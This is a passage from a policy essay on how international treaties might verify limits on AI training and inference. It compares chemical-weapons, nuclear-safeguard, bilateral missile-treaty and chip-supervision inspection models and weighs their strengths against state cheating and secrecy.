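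A volume limit could close much of this gap without revealing what the chips do. Inspectors would count the chips in a military data center, with the screens covered and the racks closed, then deduct the site's full capacity from the country's allowance as if the chips ran constantly. Armies might object to disclosing even the number of chips, though this would reveal less than it seems because satellites can already pick out large data centers.

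The CWC offers another model, because it confines defensive work on chemical weapons to one or two small declared sites instead of exempting it. An AI treaty could likewise allow each country a fixed number of military data centers, each with a fixed number of chips. These data centers would need their own buildings, because if a commercial data center rented a locked hall to an intelligence agency, inspectors would have to take the operator's word for what happened inside.

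None of this would verify a model limit, because a single rack closed to inspectors could be running the forbidden model. Advanced models already run on secret systems for good reasons. Since April 2024, the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear weapon. No government would let a foreign inspector replay the conversations from those tests.

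Washington and Beijing would therefore probably keep some military computing closed to inspectors under any agreement. Their only concrete understanding on AI by mid-2026, a 2024 statement that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, included no inspections. A limit that exempted some military computing from inspection could still restrain the commercial race, where most of the chips are. But inspectors could not check the uses of AI that each government fears most from the other.

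## Is the chemical model better than the alternatives?

Negotiators could copy other inspection systems instead of the CWC's. International inspectors track nuclear material, American and Soviet inspectors once watched each other's missile factories, and a 2025 proposal would put almost every sizeable group of AI chips under supervision. The chemical system probably suits commercial data centers best, because its drafters designed it for privately owned factories that mostly do legitimate work. But the other systems collect better evidence, and inspectors of inference would lack evidence more than anything else.

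### Why some technologies resist inspection

An inspection has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the host refuses to allow it. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that two properties of a technology determine how hard this is. They examined which of 24 weapon technologies states had managed to limit, studying some in more than one period.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on whether the two look different, need the same equipment, and are deployed differently by states, and on how fast one can become the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a fermenter that makes beer could also grow a biological weapon. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely.

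Integration is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. When integration is high, a close inspection reveals more about the host's other weapons and products. An inspector at a drone factory might learn a lot about them, whereas an inspector at a uranium enrichment plant learns little about the host's tanks, because nuclear work is isolated.

Technologies that are both hard to distinguish and highly integrated fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone." Their cases are cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biology since 1953. Of these, only biology has a treaty, and that treaty has no inspections.

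A technology can move in or out of the dead zone. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centers. American analysts could tell them apart from a distance, the United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. START I later preserved this difference by banning long-range missiles from space-launch sites, as Scher and colleagues point out. Governments could do something similar for AI by requiring companies to serve users from data centers whose links are too slow for large training runs.

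Satellites, by contrast, became harder to sort into military and civilian. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell Soviet scientific satellites from weapons. By the 1980s satellites served shipping, surveying and ordinary military units, and a spacecraft able to repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. Inference is spreading through armies and businesses much faster than satellites did.

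### Where inference fits

The table places chemicals, biology and AI on the two scales. The AI rows extend the framework and are open to argument.

| Technology | Can inspectors tell forbidden from permitted use? | What else would they see? | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Hard, but a sample can show what a plant has made | Trade secrets, few military ones | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
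| Biology since 1953 | Hard, and defensive research can look like weapons work | Trade secrets and defensive research | Treaty without inspections |
| Large training clusters | Fairly easy while a run lasts | Trade secrets and military work | No treaty |
| Inference under a volume limit | Fairly easy if inspectors count chips | Little | No treaty |
| Inference under a model or use limit | Hard | Possibly weights, users' questions and military work | No treaty |

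Vaynman and Volpe themselves put all AI in the dead zone. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in code that governments will refuse to show. They wrote in 2023, before researchers had tested replay checks that might identify a model without exposing its weights to inspectors.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places training clusters between missile silos and biology. A cluster of thousands of chips is a visible industrial site that needs a lot of power, but a chatbot company and an intelligence agency may both use it in the same week. Inference is harder to place because its position depends on what the rule limits. A volume limit that counted every chip-hour as inference, unless the operator proved otherwise, would resemble the caps on tanks and combat aircraft in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Tanks are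 easy to recognize but found throughout an army, so the parties counted them and restricted when and where inspectors could go. A limit on models or uses would require much closer inspection, and would belong in or near the dead zone.

Vaynman and Volpe give chemicals and modern biology the same scores, because the military uses of both are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and both are rare in armed forces and common in industry. Yet they put only biology in the dead zone, so the framework's two scales can't explain why chemicals got inspectors and biology didn't.

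### The treaty that never got inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, notes that 189 countries have accepted it and that it still has no independent inspection body. The Soviet Union joined at the start and then ran a huge secret weapons program, much of it inside supposedly civilian institutes.

In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that borrowed heavily from the CWC, with declarations, routine visits and short-notice investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the measures would do little to catch cheats and would put defense and business secrets at risk. Daley adds that commercial confidentiality, research on biological defenses and export controls divided the negotiators.

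Quantity probably explains much of why biological weapons are harder to verify than chemical ones. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, so the CWC can set thresholds in tonnes and inspectors can look for missing tonnes. A laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a few cells in days, so a balanced inventory proves very little. A model file is like the bacteria, because one stolen or hidden copy can become thousands. But running those copies at scale takes chips, which inspectors can count much as they weigh chemicals. Chemical methods should therefore transfer better to a limit on how much inference a company runs than to a limit on which model it runs.

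Daley worries that talks on AI would get stuck in a loop. A government that feared spying would restrict what inspectors saw. The restrictions would leave doubts about compliance, which opponents of the treaty would use to demand more access, and that demand would revive the fear of spying. Better analysis tools might make this worse, because software that detects a forbidden training run could also reveal a laboratory's research schedule from harmless-looking data.

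His example is the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspections. An AI treaty could similarly limit large training runs, which satellites and power records can help to check, but leave out inference.

### Nuclear safeguards

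The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of nuclear material. Each facility reports what it holds, and inspectors measure the material to check whether any is missing. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools for possible use on AI and describes three in detail.

- The agency has a database that collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, which analysts then check. Krawec rates an AI version highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission.
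- States can volunteer information beyond what they owe, such as extra trade data. AI companies could likewise publish more about incidents and outside audits. Krawec rates this as moderately feasible, since it depends on their willingness.
- Facilities must submit an itemized list of all their nuclear material. A data center could list its chips, memory and networking equipment. Krawec rates this as low, because it needs a central body with the power to demand the list.

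The least feasible of these options would be the most useful for verifying an inference limit. A database of public reports might reveal a new data center but not how heavily its chips were used. The low feasibility rating is less discouraging because a treaty limiting inference would need such a body anyway.

The IAEA's equipment is a better precedent for continuous recording than anything the OPCW uses in industry. Scher and colleagues cite the agency's figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

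The IAEA's record against cheating states is mixed. Iraq ran a secret weapons program while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the agency learned the extent of it only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency did not approve a model agreement giving inspectors wider access until 1997. In 1992, however, its samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons anyway. The OPCW's routine industry inspections have not publicly produced a comparable finding.

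Nuclear accounting would transfer poorly to inference because it detects stolen plutonium by finding it missing at the next count, while a chip that spends a week on forbidden work is still in its rack. Governments also accept nuclear inspections partly because the technology is isolated. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal civilian nuclear technology, but Vaynman and Volpe found no sign in the records that the officials worried about wider military secrets. Few governments would be so relaxed about inspections of their data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that the nuclear system took decades to build, and finds a stronger analogy in the CWC's control of ingredients.

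The nuclear treaty also allows five countries, including the United States and China, to keep their weapons, and inspections of their civilian facilities are voluntary. An AI agreement modeled on it would place the weakest obligations on those two countries, which run the most inference.

### Two rivals inspecting each other

Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors at Votkinsk could weigh and scan vehicles leaving the Soviet factory, but they couldn't go inside. A network tap on a data center's outside links has the same limitation. This limitation matters more for AI, because a missile has to leave the factory before anyone can deploy it, while research agents can work for months and send out very little.

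Even this limited access worried both governments. According to Vaynman and Volpe, officials feared that inspectors would use the visits to observe other weapons and factories, so the treaty ended inspections after a set period and left later monitoring to national intelligence. START I, signed in 1991, offers a closer precedent for AI. Each side had to hand over nearly all the data its missiles transmitted in test flights, along with the equipment to play it back. An AI operator could similarly give inspectors its logs and the software to check them.

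A two-party agreement has advantages for the United States and China. Each would trust its own inspectors, neither would have to win over 190 other governments, and nobody could disable the system by failing to pay an organization in The Hague. It would also fit the two countries' existing AI dialogue. In August 2026, IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government use that dialogue to prepare verification measures.

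However, such agreements depend on the relationship between the two countries. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. New START, which capped the two countries' deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. A two-party agreement would also not cover chips in other countries unless those countries cooperated, and inference is easy to move abroad.

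### What past treaties did

The treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined, signed between 1959 and 2015, also show who usually does the inspecting. In two-party treaties, states inspected each other 95 percent of the time, and international organizations did the inspecting 4.9 percent of the time. In treaties with many members, international organizations did it 47.4 percent of the time. The percentages for international organizations fit 3 of 61 mechanisms and 18 of 38, so the samples are small. The figures also show what governments chose, not how well it worked. Still, the pattern makes sense, because two states can arrange mutual visits but hundreds can't, and a suspected state finds it harder to dismiss a neutral inspector's report as politics.

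They also found ten clauses that forbade interference with the other side's satellites and similar monitoring, and seven that banned concealment. All 17 were in two-party treaties. An AI treaty with many members could include such clauses too, and probably should, because satellites and power data are among the few ways to find an undeclared data center.

They propose a new organization because they don't want to give the IAEA extra duties. It would be modeled on the OPCW, especially in its dealings with industry. But its main source of information would be the monitoring network described earlier, patterned on the 337 facilities built for the nuclear test ban treaty, with on-site inspections as a backup.

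They give three reasons why the arms control analogy is weak. First, sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train both a medical model and a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether an ability is dangerous, not just detect a substance. This is a little unfair to the CWC, whose inspectors spend most of their time in plants making things like ink ingredients, but it is right that AI inspectors would need a different kind of evidence. Second, inspectorates would struggle to hire staff because AI companies pay so much more. Third, the CWC's procedures from 1997 still mostly work, while AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months.

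### Supervising every chip

Scher and colleagues take a different approach. Their draft agreement, designed to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task), limits the total number of operations in a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed techniques |
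| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |
| Further training of models that existed before the agreement | Banned above 10²³ |

The upper line of 10²⁴ operations is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴. The agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities fits these lines. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower line of 10²² operations and two years to reach the upper one, so a cheat with a small hidden cluster could do little forbidden training.

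The same arithmetic gives no protection against inference, because 16 H100-equivalents can run hundreds of agents from the first day. The draft mostly treats inference as safe and would let companies keep running existing models under supervision.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge this choice, writing that it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. In August 2025, they judged that existing models didn't clearly do enough research to advance superintelligence much. That judgment has dated quickly, because METR has since seen models complete long software tasks. By their reasoning, once a model can do serious harm or substantially automate AI research, an agreement has to control inference as well as training, with more invasive methods.

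The supervision that Scher and colleagues propose would still be far tighter than the CWC's. Governments would have 120 days to list all covered chips and would update the list at least every 90 days. If inspectors couldn't verify what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. At that rate, 500 data centers would need 1,000 inspectors, about ten times as many as the OPCW has. These inspectors would cost roughly €174 million a year at the OPCW's average per post.

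The draft's political arrangements are weaker than its monitoring. A council that initially consists of the United States and China must approve challenge inspections by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Under the CWC, the accused state has no vote on the inspection.

### Five tests

| Test | Chemical | Nuclear | Two-party | Every chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
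| Scale | Thousands of plants, most of them rarely visited | More than 1,300 facilities, with cameras and seals | A few sites | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Dual use | Designed for it, but needs physical traces | Tracks material with few other uses | Mostly avoids the problem | Separates training from inference, but not harmful inference from harmless |
| Secrecy | Negotiated access, which most companies accept | Easier because nuclear work is isolated | Keeps inspectors at the gate | Constant monitoring, with lighter methods at sensitive sites |
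| Speed of change | Schedules changed once in more than 20 years | Wider access took six years after Iraq | Both sides must agree | Urgent changes apply at once for 30 days |
| Cheating by a state | Syria hid weapons for over a decade | Missed Iraq, caught North Korea | Each side also spies on the other, but either can leave | Requires finding existing chips |

The best argument for the chemical model is that it has already been used for the most similar job, inspecting private businesses that nobody accuses of anything. The convention's members include the United States, China and Russia, and the ban itself has no privileged group like the five nuclear powers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* models its proposal on the OPCW for similar reasons, with layers that range from reports by the chips themselves to on-site audits and challenge inspections. Its claim that the OPCW's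 layers make covert weapons programs difficult to maintain without detection is too generous, given what happened in Syria.

The best argument against the chemical model is that most governments no longer wanted chemical weapons when they signed the CWC, but they want more inference every year. The missile treaties are a better guide here, because they capped weapons that both sides wanted to keep. Their inspectors could also count large objects instead of relying on residues.

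The argument against the chemical model is stronger for some limits than for others. For a volume limit, an organization like the OPCW with a nuclear-style inventory of chips looks better than any one alternative. For a model limit, the tighter supervision that Scher and colleagues propose would be more convincing, if governments accepted it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject such agreements altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*.

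None of the four systems could verify most use limits. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate behavior whose effects others can observe. The 1925 Geneva Protocol did this by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. An AI equivalent would be the purpose rule suggested earlier, which would ban using any model to attack power grids. But governments could respond to a violation only after the damage was done, and they would first have to work out who did it.
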